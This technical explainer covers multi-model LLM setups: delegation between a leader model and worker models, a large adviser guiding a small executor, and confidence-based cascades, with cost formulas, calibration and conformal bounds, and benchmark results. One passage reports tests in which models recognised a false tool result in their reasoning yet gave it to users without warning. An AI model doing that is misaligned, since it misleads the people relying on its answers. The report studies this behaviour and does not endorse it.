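When a large model leads and smaller ones assist, the expensive model plans and the cheaper ones do most of the reading and writing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* gives Anthropic's figures for BrowseComp, a set of questions that take long web searches to answer. When Fable 5 directed several workers running the cheaper Sonnet 5, it reached 96 per cent of its solo performance at 46 per cent of the cost.

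A model with strong general ability can still be a bad leader. In *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026) tried all 81 ways of assigning nine models to two roles on HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from several documents. The planner was supposed to pass work to a solver that had search tools. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the nine on its own, was the worst planner, scoring about 32 per cent whichever solver it had. It tended to answer from memory, and the logs from seven of its nine pairings contain no calls to the solver. A rule forcing the planner to delegate might have fixed this. The best pair, with Ministral 3 8B (the cheapest planner) leading and Opus solving, scored 74.3 per cent.

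Plans also have to suit the model that carries them out. In *DCAS* (2026), an executor with 30 billion parameters scored 57.8 per cent with plans from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54.2 to 56.0 per cent with plans from the more capable Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that Opus's plans required reasoning the executor couldn't do, or that the coding software around the models suited Sonnet's style. Both explanations are conjectures, and the gap is only 2 to 4 points.

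A small model can lead well if it is trained to. In the Nvidia-led project *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Orchestrator. It works in up to 50 turns, and in each turn it reasons about the task, picks a tool and reads the result. The tools include web search, a program that runs code, models specialised in code or maths, and general models up to GPT-5. Orchestrator is given only a short description of each of the other models, which a language model wrote after reading how that model had handled ten sample tasks.

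During training, the leader attempts each task several times. A failed attempt earns a reward of 0, and a successful one earns

R = sum over k of wₖ × (mₖ − minₖ) / (maxₖ − minₖ)

Each m is a measurement of the attempt: whether it solved the task, its negated cost, its negated duration, or how often it called a particular tool. The minimum and maximum come from the whole batch of attempts, and w is the user's weight for that measurement. Suppose three attempts succeed at a cost of 5, 10 and 25 cents, and a fourth fails at 15 cents. If the user weights solving the task at 1 and cost at 0.5, the rewards are 1.5, 1.375, 1.0 and 0. Training then makes the cheapest successful behaviour more probable.

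Su and colleagues compared leaders on Humanity's Last Exam, FRAMES (factual reasoning) and τ²-Bench (use of software functions). All the leaders had basic tools such as search. The costs are averages over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES.

| Leader | Can it call other models? | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
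| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | Yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator (Qwen3-8B after training) | Yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

The last two rows start from the same model, so the difference between them shows the effect of training. Training raised all three scores and cut the cost by two thirds. Before training, Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5. When GPT-5 led, it instead delegated most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini and did worse than when it had no other models to call.

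Newer models have beaten these scores. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 alone, without tools and at its lowest effort setting, scored about 53 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam for about 30 cents a question. Much of Orchestrator's score came from its workers. It still beat the other leaders when given a set of models it had not been trained with, and without GPT-5, but it scored only 22.0.

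### What it costs to pass context

Moving a conversation from one model to another can cost more than you would expect from the list prices. Martin explains that Anthropic's servers store the processed form of a prompt and charge a fraction of the normal price to read it again, but the stored copy works for only one model. Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, lists Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and Sonnet 5 at $2, with stored text at a tenth of the input price. Opus can reread 50,000 stored tokens for 2.5 cents, while Sonnet's first reading of them costs 10 cents. Sonnet's output is $15 per million tokens cheaper, so switching for a single turn saves money only if Sonnet writes more than 5,000 tokens.

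Sending the worker a brief of 2,000 tokens instead costs 0.4 cents, but the worker then has to find whatever the brief leaves out. Garg (2026), in *The Orchestrator's Tax*, describes a programming session with four workers in which two had to learn the same part of the code separately. Garg now gives tasks that need the same background to one worker.

A leader can also take in too much from its workers. When Garg's leader checked on its workers, it twice pulled in a worker's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long. That text stayed in the leader's context for every later turn, adding to the cost and competing with the material the leader needed. Garg had no token counts for individual calls, so the size of the effect is unknown. Long waits for a worker also add to the cost, because Anthropic's stored copy of the leader's context expires after five minutes by default, and storing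 it again costs 1.25 times the normal input price.

Short summaries solve the cost problem but are harder to check. Yang and colleagues had a worker summarise documents for leaders that never saw the originals, and replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. The leaders repeated the false claim 40.1 per cent of the time. When they answered questions about a long document from a worker's report, they adopted the false claim 94.7 per cent of the time. The error would then carry into any later stage.

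### A small executor that consults a large adviser

Anthropic sells this arrangement as the advisor tool. The executor is a cheaper general model such as Haiku or Sonnet, and the adviser is usually the more capable Opus or Fable. A fine-tuned specialist might use advice less well, since its training may have made it worse at following general instructions.

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, describes the exchange between executor and adviser. The executor works on the task until it decides to call the adviser. The call is empty, so the executor doesn't write a question. Anthropic's server sends the adviser the full transcript: the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, all earlier turns and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The adviser has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test. It returns advice,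 typically 400 to 700 tokens, and the executor continues. If the call fails, the executor continues without advice.

If the adviser receives the whole transcript, a badly phrased question can't mislead it, but the developer pays for it to read everything. Anthropic describes the adviser's output as its largest cost. At Opus 5's list prices, a typical call's 1,600 tokens of reasoning and advice cost 4 cents, as much as reading 8,000 tokens. Reading a 40,000-token transcript costs 20 cents, so on long tasks reading costs more than output. Developers can have the server store the adviser's copy of the transcript, which breaks even at about three calls per conversation. In the coding program Claude Code, the adviser processes the full transcript again on each call, according to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*.

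The tool requires an adviser at least as capable as the executor, so it does not support using a small model trained to advise a large one.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its adviser scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems, and cost 11.9 per cent less per task. Adding a more expensive model as an adviser can lower the total cost if its advice prevents enough failed attempts.

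But the two runs differed in more than the adviser. The run with Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how much to reason before it acts. The advised run had thinking switched off and used a prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding. Thinking uses output tokens, so switching it off could explain some or all of the saving. Switching it off probably didn't raise the score, though the prompt may have. Anthropic would need to run Sonnet alone with thinking off to separate these effects, and it reports no such run for this benchmark.

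The BrowseComp result is cleaner. Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7 per cent alone and 41.2 per cent with Opus advising, both times with thinking off and without the coding prompt. The gap is too large to be chance on 1,266 questions. The pair cost 85 per cent less than Sonnet alone but scored 29 per cent lower, which implies that Sonnet scored about 58 per cent. A builder who needs accuracy more than savings would have gained more by replacing Haiku with Sonnet than by adding Opus as an adviser.

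According to later figures from Anthropic, also in The Decoder's article, Sonnet 5 consulted Fable 5 about once per task. The pair reached about 92 per cent of Fable 5's solo performance on SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, at 63 per cent of the cost.

Anthropic suggests that developers compare the small model alone, the small model advised by the large one, and the large model alone. Martin's article gives a reason to add a fourth run, with the large model at a low effort setting, because a stronger model that reasons briefly can cost less than a weaker one that reasons at length.

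### When the executor should ask

An executor has to detect when it needs help, and cheaper models often don't. Anthropic tested a reminder that appears before the executor's second turn if the executor hasn't yet requested advice. The reminder raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet's results, and slightly lowered Opus's.

When reminded, Haiku asked for advice immediately in 98 per cent of attempts and Sonnet in 74 per cent, whether or not there was anything useful to ask about. On tasks where the executor normally made its first call at turn 7 or later, the early reminder coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. The adviser receives only the transcript, which at turn 2 may contain little more than the task description. An early call can also replace a better-timed one. Developers should therefore find out when their executor usually asks for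 advice and set the reminder to appear later than that.

A stricter prompt makes Haiku consult the adviser before its first change to any file, even a one-line edit. A close variant raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7.5 points on an internal coding benchmark but lowered its score on a browsing benchmark by about 4 points. In coding, the natural time for advice is just before the first edit, which commits the executor to an approach. Web research often has no such point because each result can change the next query, which may be why the rule lowered the score there. A similar rule for Opus raised scores by 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had consulted the adviser too rarely, but made it do so too often on others, so the rule had almost no overall effect.

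For coding, Anthropic recommends that the executor first call the adviser after looking through the relevant files and before starting to write. On hard tasks, it recommends another call once the changes and test results are in the transcript. The executor should save its work before this second call, in case the session ends while the adviser is running. Most of these figures come from Anthropic's internal tests, and Anthropic gives the number of tasks for only a few of them.

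### When advice conflicts with the evidence

The executor may have found evidence that the adviser missed or underweighted. Anthropic's recommended prompt tells the executor to take the advice seriously but to adapt if a step fails in practice or if a source, such as the file itself, contradicts a specific claim. A passing test that the executor wrote is not enough to reject the advice, because the test may not cover the problem the advice addresses. If evidence the executor already has conflicts with the advice, it should call the adviser again to find out what should decide between them. The call can't include a question, so the executor must first describe the conflict in its own text, which the adviser will read.

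Anthropic doesn't report how often executors follow these rules, and tests by Yang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do so reliably. Models in those tests sometimes questioned a false tool result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, then gave the user the false one without a warning. Those errors came from tools, and an executor may be even less likely to contradict an adviser that its prompt describes as a stronger model. Developers can check by setting tasks where a file contradicts the likely advice and reading what the executor does. For this test they need an adviser that returns plain text, such as Opus 4.8, because some, including Opus 5.5, return encrypted advice that only the executor can read.

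A mistake is harder to notice when the adviser agrees with it. The tool pairs only Anthropic's own models, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company more often give the same wrong answer. The adviser also reads the executor's account of the problem before giving its view. A final check by the adviser is therefore less independent than one by a separate test suite or by a model that sees only the task and the result.

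### Matching the arrangement to the task

Giving the large model the specialist's label as evidence works best for single decisions with a fixed set of answers, when the builder knows how often the specialist is right on each kind of case. The clinic's billing codes fit these conditions well. The large model also needs a way to judge the label, such as the coding rules in its prompt. Otherwise it will tend to copy the label, and the clinic could use the classifier alone.

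Delegation is better for work that splits into separate parts, each with a result much shorter than the material it draws on, such as searching many sources or reading a stack of contracts. It can also protect private data, because a worker model on a clinic's own computer can read patient records and return only totals. Delegation works poorly when every part needs the same background.

A large adviser suits long tasks in which most steps are routine and a few choices determine the outcome, such as a software change that affects many files. Anthropic considers it a weaker fit for single questions, where there is nothing to plan, and for work that needs the large model's full ability on every turn. It is the worst of the three for privacy when the adviser runs in the cloud, because the adviser receives the contents of every file the executor has read.

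When more than one role assignment looks reasonable, testing them is often affordable. Hua and colleagues spent $51.90 to run all 81 pairs on 199 HotpotQA questions, and a search method that concentrates on promising combinations cut the evaluation cost by 62 to 76 per cent across their four benchmarks. They also asked a strong language model to predict good combinations from descriptions of the models, but its suggestions for HotpotQA were poor.

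## Setting the point at which a small model hands over

In a cascade, the small model answers first. A program keeps that answer unless a deferral score, usually some measure of the small model's confidence, falls below a threshold, in which case it passes the query to the large model. A useful score has to distinguish the errors that the large model can fix, which is harder than detecting the small model's errors.

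### The escalation rule

By the time the program decides, the builder has already paid for the small model's answer, so only the cost of calling the large model, c, still matters. Let v be the cost of a wrong answer, and let p_S and p_L be the probabilities that the small and the large model are right on this query. Keeping the answer carries an expected loss of v(1 − p_S). Escalating carries one of v(1 − p_L) + c. Escalation therefore pays when

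v × (p_L − p_S) > c

If a wrong billing code costs the clinic $2 to correct and a call to the large model costs 10 cents, the clinic should escalate a note when the large model's chance of getting the code right is more than 5 percentage points higher than the small model's. If the small model has a 50 per cent chance and the large model has a 52 per cent chance, the note should stay with the small model, even if the small model's confidence is low.

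A builder with a fixed budget can also use p_L − p_S without assigning a dollar cost to errors. The program ranks queries by this difference and escalates them from the highest down until the budget is spent. The gain per dollar on the last query escalated shows how much a slightly larger budget would help.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that no rule does better than this one for a given pair of models. The familiar confidence threshold, which goes back to a rule C. Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer, is the special case that assumes the second model is always right. With p_L = 1, the condition becomes p_S < 1 − c/v, or p_S < 0.95 for the clinic, and no longer depends on the large model's reliability. The threshold also works if the large model is equally reliable on every query, or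 if ranking queries by the small model's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the difference.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, brought cascades to commercial language models. Their system trains a small encoder to judge whether an answer is good enough, and an optimiser chooses the order of the models and a threshold for each stage, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes. They reported matching the best single model at up to 98 per cent lower cost, though the saving was 80 per cent on one benchmark they worked through in detail. The 98 per cent figure also reflects 2023 prices, when fees differed by up to a factor of 100. The encoder judges only the current answer, so it doesn't estimate how well the next model would answer the same query.

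This omission matters most when the second model is good at only some of the work. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with a larger second model that had seen every dog picture in the training set but few others. A confidence threshold sent any doubtful image to the second model, which did badly on images that weren't of dogs. The clinical equivalent is a note full of the clinic's own abbreviations. The classifier may be unsure of the note, but the large model has never seen the abbreviations.

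### Calibration and ranking

Nobody can observe p_S and p_L directly, so the builder has to estimate them from the score. A calibrated score matches the frequency of right answers: of all the answers with a confidence near 0.8, about 80 per cent are right. To check this, the builder sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose that the classifier has an average confidence of 0.90 on 60 notes and codes 45 of them correctly, which is 75 per cent. On another 40 notes its average confidence is 0.60, and it codes 22 correctly, or 55 per cent. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

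0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.11

Simple corrections can reduce this error a good deal. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a model's raw score z with σ(az + b), where σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1, and fits a and b on labelled questions. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, this cut the calibration error on questions not used for fitting from 0.183 to 0.090.

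A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still be no help in choosing which notes to escalate. If the classifier is right on 70 per cent of notes and gives every one of them a confidence of 0.70, its calibration error is zero, but the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Choosing requires scores that rank right answers above wrong ones, which builders measure with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) explains that this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

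Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found that the confidence score with the lower calibration error can also have the lower resolution, meaning that accuracy varies less between answers with high and low scores. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 842 questions, comparing the confidence that a model states in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070, because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28 per cent, but sampling agreement had twice the resolution.

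With a fixed budget, the score only has to rank queries well, because the builder can set the threshold to escalate the right number of them. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) doesn't need even a good ranking. It sorts scores into levels and learns from experience when to defer at each one, so it can work even when answers at higher levels are less accurate than those at lower levels. Calibration matters when the builder wants to use the score directly in an escalation rule that also includes dollar amounts.

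### Why equally good scores give different results

In the earlier example of 100 questions, the small model gets 70 right and the large one 85. Only the large model is right on 21, only the small one on 6, and neither on 9. Suppose a call to the small model costs 1 unit and a call to the large one costs 10. Two deferral scores, A and B, each send 40 questions to the large model. For each score, those 40 include 26 of the small model's 30 errors and 14 false alarms, which are questions the small model had right. The two scores are therefore equally good at finding the small model's errors.

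| | Score A | Score B | Random choice (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions escalated | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Small model's errors among them | 26 | 26 | 12 |
| Errors that the large model fixes | 21 | 17 | 8.4 |
| Right answers that it spoils | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Final accuracy | 89% | 85% | 76% |
| Average cost per question | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With score A, the cascade escalates every question that only the large model can answer, plus 5 that neither model can. With score B, it escalates all 9 that neither model can answer and misses 4 that only the large model can. The cascade is 4 points more accurate than the large model alone with score A, but only matches it with score B. In both cases it costs half as much as the large model alone.

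*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) gives a formula that separates the two effects. The gain over random escalation is the number of extra small-model errors escalated, minus the number of extra questions escalated that the large model gets wrong. Escalating 40 questions at random would include 12 of the small model's 30 errors and 6 of the large model's 15. Both scores escalate 26 of the small model's errors, 14 more than chance. Score A escalates 7 of the large model's errors and score B escalates 11, which is 1 and 5 more than chance. Score A therefore gains 13 points over random escalation's 76, and score B gains 9.

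Zellinger and Thomson treat the second term as negligible in practice. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows that it often isn't. He derives the same kind of identity for the whole range of thresholds. With a_S and a_L for the two models' accuracies, the gain over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is

a_S(1 − a_S)(AUROC_S − ½) − a_L(1 − a_L)(AUROC_L − ½)

Both AUROCs are computed from the small model's score. AUROC_S measures how well that score predicts whether the small model is right, and AUROC_L measures how well it predicts whether the large model will be right. If the small model's accuracy is 0.70 and the large model's is 0.85, the weights in front of the brackets are 0.21 and 0.1275. With an AUROC_S of 0.80 and an AUROC_L of 0.60, the average gain is 5.0 points. If both are 0.80, the gain drops to 2.5 points. A score that mainly detects hard questions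 raises both AUROCs, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

In Bouchard's measurements on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, one score predicted the first model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.747 and the later model's with 0.637. Escalating by that score beat random escalation by 2.8 points on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, another score had an AUROC of 0.748 for the first model and 0.726 for the later one, and the gain was only 0.3 points. The models' accuracies also differ between the two benchmarks, but a builder who looked only at the first model's AUROC would have expected similar gains.

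### What a second and a third model add

Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and tested them on five benchmarks with nine deferral scores. For each of 500 budgets, he chose the best models and thresholds on half the questions and tested them on the other half, repeating this over 50 random splits. On average, two-model cascades beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points, depending on the benchmark and the deferral score.

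Some of that gain doesn't depend on the score. A builder who uses a single model, and whose budget falls between the prices of two, has to take the cheaper one. A cascade can spend the rest of the budget by sending some queries to the more expensive model, even if they are picked at random. On MATH, two-model cascades gained 2.1 to 3.5 points over single models, but the seven confidence-based scores beat random escalation by less than 0.4 points, so most of the gain there probably came from combining models at two prices.

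A third model added almost nothing. Letting the search use three, four or five models instead of two brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. The search often picked longer cascades because they did better on the questions used for tuning, but that advantage rarely carried over to new questions.

Bouchard then replaced the real scores with simulated ones to find out why. When a simulated score reflected only whether its own model was right, with an AUROC of 0.9, adding a third model gained between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. Real scores in his two-model cascades had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.80. When he mixed in the difficulty that all the models share and kept the AUROC at 0.9, the gains from a third model disappeared. With as much shared difficulty as the simulation allowed, escalating by score was on average worse than escalating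 at random on three of the five benchmarks. The models tested are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may share more or fewer errors, but the identity holds for any pair of models.

### Comparing deferral scores

Token probabilities require no extra computation, since the model calculates them as it writes. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, but using it as the score penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer scores 0.60 and a 50-token answer 0.08. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) reports this bias in translation and finds that averaging over the tokens overcorrects, so the cascade escalates too many short outputs. Quantiles worked better. A low quantile, such as the probability that only a tenth of the tokens fall below, can pick up a few doubtful words that an average would hide. Length is also somewhat informative, because very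 long translations often contained repetitions that a larger model could avoid.

Trained predictors need labelled examples. One kind, used in FrugalGPT, predicts whether the small model is right. Another, following a proposal by Jitkrittum and colleagues, targets the escalation rule directly. The builder runs both models on labelled queries and marks each query +1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small one is, and 0 otherwise. A small regression model then learns to predict that mark from the small model's output, so the decision doesn't require a call to the large model. Bouchard tested both kinds of predictor on the same inputs, which were numerical summaries of the prompt and the response. The table shows how many points two-model cascades gained over single models.

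| Benchmark | Five token-probability scores | Trained on the current model's correctness | Trained on the next model's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.5 to 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 5.3 to 6.5 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH | 2.3 to 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA | 7.0 to 8.2 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.8 to 7.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Training on the advantage beat training on correctness on four of the five benchmarks and tied on the fifth. It beat the best free score on three. However, it needs more data. In the 100-question example, only 27 questions are labelled +1 or −1, and the predictor learns little from the other 73. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that even a very small network could memorise its training set and then fail on new images. If the small model's output doesn't help predict the large model's errors, the predictor can do no better than a confidence threshold.

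Hao and colleagues use a simpler version. They sort labelled queries into bins by the small model's confidence, calculate the large model's average advantage in each bin, and send queries from the bins with the greatest advantage to the large model. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, this method beat a trained router on all five language benchmarks, and varying the number of bins from 5 to 100 made little difference.

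Self-checking means asking the small model how sure it is. Moslem and Kelleher describe two versions, in which the model gives a number either with its answer or in reply to a follow-up question, and report that neither tracks correctness well. Self-checking works better when combined with other methods, such as worked examples of checking or light fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues show that the stated number is unreliable. They asked the same models for a figure from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer would lose points. The strongest correlation between any two of these was 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet in 27 per cent of those cases the model chose to pass when it had the option. All the models they tested were small, like those that go first in a cascade.

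Agreement among samples ranks answers better, but it multiplies the cost of the first step. If a call to the large model costs ten times as much as a call to the small one, ten samples from the small model cost as much as one call to the large model, and the cascade can no longer save money. Sampling makes sense when the small model runs on the builder's own hardware and costs close to nothing, or when its answers are very short.

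No single uncertainty score is best in every setting. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of measuring a small model's uncertainty in more than 1,500 settings and found that the choice of measure strongly affected the result. The spread of the scores depended more on the model and the measure than on the dataset. A threshold set for one small model therefore doesn't transfer to another, even for the same task.

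### What a conformal guarantee covers

All of these thresholds come from trial on labelled data, and none of them guarantees a particular error rate. Conformal prediction gives a limited guarantee. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) applies it to questions with a fixed list of possible answers. The builder chooses an error level α, such as 0.05. The small model then answers each of n labelled questions 16 times, and each possible answer gets a score of 1 minus its share of the samples. The builder lists the scores of the correct answers in ascending order and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. With 200 questions and α = 0.05, the cutoff is the 191st score.

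For a new question, the cascade keeps every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff. If exactly one remains, the cascade returns it. Otherwise it passes the question to the large model, which goes through the same steps with its own cutoff. Suppose the small model gives answer A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. The scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. A cutoff of 0.50 leaves only A, so the cascade returns A. A cutoff of 0.80 leaves A and B, so the question goes to the large model. A smaller α raises the cutoff, which keeps more answers and sends more questions to the large model.

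Under the theorem, the probability that a cascade of K models settles on a single remaining answer that is wrong is at most Kα. To keep this to at most 5 per cent with two models, the builder can set α to 0.025. The theorem assumes that the labelled questions and the new ones are exchangeable, which in practice means that they come from the same stream of work and that nothing has changed in between. It assumes nothing about how accurate or well calibrated the models are.

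The guarantee limits errors as a share of all queries, including those on which the cascade never settles. If the cascade settles on only 10 per cent of queries, a 5 per cent bound would allow half of those answers to be wrong. The bound is also an average over all kinds of query, so the clinic could stay within it and still miscode most of its rare diagnoses. When the large model is left with several candidates, the cascade returns the most frequent one with no guarantee. Dou and colleagues also give a tighter bound, α instead of Kα, but it requires a further assumption that their data can't confirm.

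In Dou and colleagues' tests with Llama models at α = 0.10, the remaining set missed the correct answer in at most 13 per cent of cases on eight benchmarks, well below the bound of 20 per cent. On some benchmarks, the method met the bound by ruling out few or no answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with up to ten options, the small model's median set contained all ten, and every question went to the large model. Dou and colleagues report better accuracy than the best ordinary threshold on 49 of 72 combinations of model family and benchmark, but they chose the settings for both methods using the test questions, so the comparison gives little evidence of how either would perform in use. They also sampled the large model 16 times in every comparison. Their large model costs 2.7 times as much as the small one, so 16 samples from the small model cost about six times as much as a single large-model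 call.

They also give a break-even point that applies to every two-model cascade. If the small model costs c_S per query, the large model costs c_L, and the small model keeps a share s of the queries, the average cost is c_S + (1 − s)c_L. This is less than c_L only when s exceeds c_S/c_L. At their prices, the small model has to keep more than 37 per cent of the queries for the cascade to save money. If the large model costs ten times as much as the small one, the small model has to keep more than 10 per cent.

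### Confident errors and changed inputs

In the 100-question example, both scores leave 4 of the small model's errors among the 60 answers that the cascade keeps. The small model gave these answers with high confidence, so they never reach the large model. A threshold that escalates more answers will eventually catch some of these errors, but it will also escalate many right answers, and the large model will replace a few of those with wrong ones.

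Escalating more cases can reduce accuracy when the first model is the stronger one, as a good specialist may be. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports on cascades that begin with the most accurate of several judges. For three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the first judge passed on 20 to 30 per cent of cases, and fell when it passed on more. For another type, any escalation made the result worse.

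Escalating queries that neither model can answer also wastes money. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave some classes of training images random labels, so that both models could only guess at them. The confidence threshold kept escalating those images, while the trained predictors learned not to. In the clinic, notes that neither model can handle should go to a member of staff.

A threshold can also stop working because the inputs change. The clearest experiments use image classifiers, so they only suggest what might happen with text. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tuned a cascade on clean pictures, then degraded the pictures without changing the threshold. On a task with ten classes, mild noise left the large model at 84 per cent accuracy and the small one at 67, so escalation could still have helped. But the noise roughly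 halved the quality of the cascade's choices about which pictures to escalate, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. On a task with a hundred classes, heavy noise pushed both models below 10 per cent accuracy, and no threshold could have helped.

The third failure is the hardest to notice. When the images degraded gradually over 30 frames, the ten-class cascade's accuracy fell from 92 per cent to between 80 and 85, and its escalation rate fell from about 50 per cent to between 34 and 39. The small model grew more confident as it became less accurate. An operator monitoring only the bill and the steadiness of the answers would have thought the system was improving.

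Hao and colleagues are more optimistic. Their cascade stayed well above random escalation on a deliberately altered version of MMLU. It also beat random escalation on ImageNet pictures, but by a smaller margin when the pictures were degraded. On a scale where random escalation scores 0.50, the cascade scored 0.80 on clean pictures, 0.64 under the heaviest noise and only 0.54 under the heaviest fog.

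### When the large model alone is cheaper

A cascade that saves on calls but makes more mistakes can cost more overall. Zellinger and Thomson put both on one scale by adding the price of an error, which is the most that the user would pay to avoid one mistake. The total cost per query is then the cost of the calls plus the error rate times that price. Suppose that a cascade with a mediocre score reaches 80 per cent accuracy at a cost of 5, against 85 per cent at a cost of 10 for the large model alone. The totals are equal when

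5 + 0.20 × price = 10 + 0.15 × price

which gives a price of 100, or ten times the cost of a large-model call. If a call costs 1 cent, the large model alone is the cheaper choice as soon as a mistake costs more than 10 cents.

Zellinger and Thomson found a similar figure in practice. They tested cascades on the hardest problems in MATH, with Qwen3 235B as the second model and three others in turn as the first. The first model checked its own answer to decide whether to escalate. When waiting time cost nothing, the second model alone generally beat the cascades once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. Putting a price on waiting favours the cascades, because the second model reasons at length and is slow to answer. At 50 cents per minute of waiting, the threshold rose to $10 per mistake, and at $10 per minute it rose to $1,000.

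For comparison, they estimate the price of a diagnostic error at about $333, based on malpractice payouts and the chance that an error leads to a claim. This estimate leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so the true price must be higher. They advise using the strongest available model for most work that people now do.

But one of their own cascades, with Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, beat the second model alone in most scenarios, even when each mistake cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was worse at the problems than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but better at recognising its own errors. It also graded all the answers in the experiment, which may have biased the results in its favour, and with 405 billion parameters it is not a small model.

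The advice holds when the cascade is less accurate than the large model, as it usually is if the first model has no information that the second lacks. With score A in the earlier example, the cascade is both cheaper and more accurate than the large model, so it is the better choice whatever the price of an error. A cascade is more likely to achieve this if its first model is a specialist trained on private records than if it is a smaller general model.

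### Setting and rechecking the threshold

The builder can reuse the labelled queries that were used to compare the two models, adding the small model's confidence score and the cost of each answer. The builder sets the threshold on half of the queries and tests it on the other half. Suppose the clinic sorts 1,000 notes from the first half by the classifier's confidence and divides them into five equal groups.

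| Classifier's confidence | Classifier right | Large model right | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40% | 66% | 26 points |
| Second | 58% | 86% | 28 points |
| Third | 72% | 88% | 16 points |
| Fourth | 85% | 91% | 6 points |
| Highest fifth | 95% | 94% | −1 point |

A call to the classifier costs 1 unit, a call to the large model 10 and a wrong code 100, so escalation is worthwhile when it raises accuracy by more than 10/100, or 10 percentage points. The clinic should therefore escalate the lowest three groups. This gives 84 per cent accuracy with an average call cost of 7 units per note, for a total of 7 + 0.16 × 100 = 23 units. The total is 25 for the large model alone and 31 for the classifier alone. If the lowest group had shown a gain of only 5 points, perhaps because those notes were illegible, the clinic should have sent them to its staff and escalated the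 two groups above. It could choose those groups from a table like this one, but not with a single threshold.

The builder should use the second half of the labelled notes to check whether the gain is real, comparing the cascade with each model alone and with random escalation at the same rate. The comparison with random escalation shows how much the score adds beyond the effect of mixing two models with different prices. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows why the threshold needs testing on separate data. On six sets of grading tasks, a cascade matched the best language-model judge for 10 to 59 per cent of its cost when the researchers chose the threshold on the same data they reported. When they chose it on one half of the data, the cascade matched that judge on the other half only 46 to 64 per cent of the time. They had picked the smallest threshold that reached the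 target, and such a threshold has roughly an even chance of falling short on new data. A builder who needs a certain accuracy should aim a few points above it.

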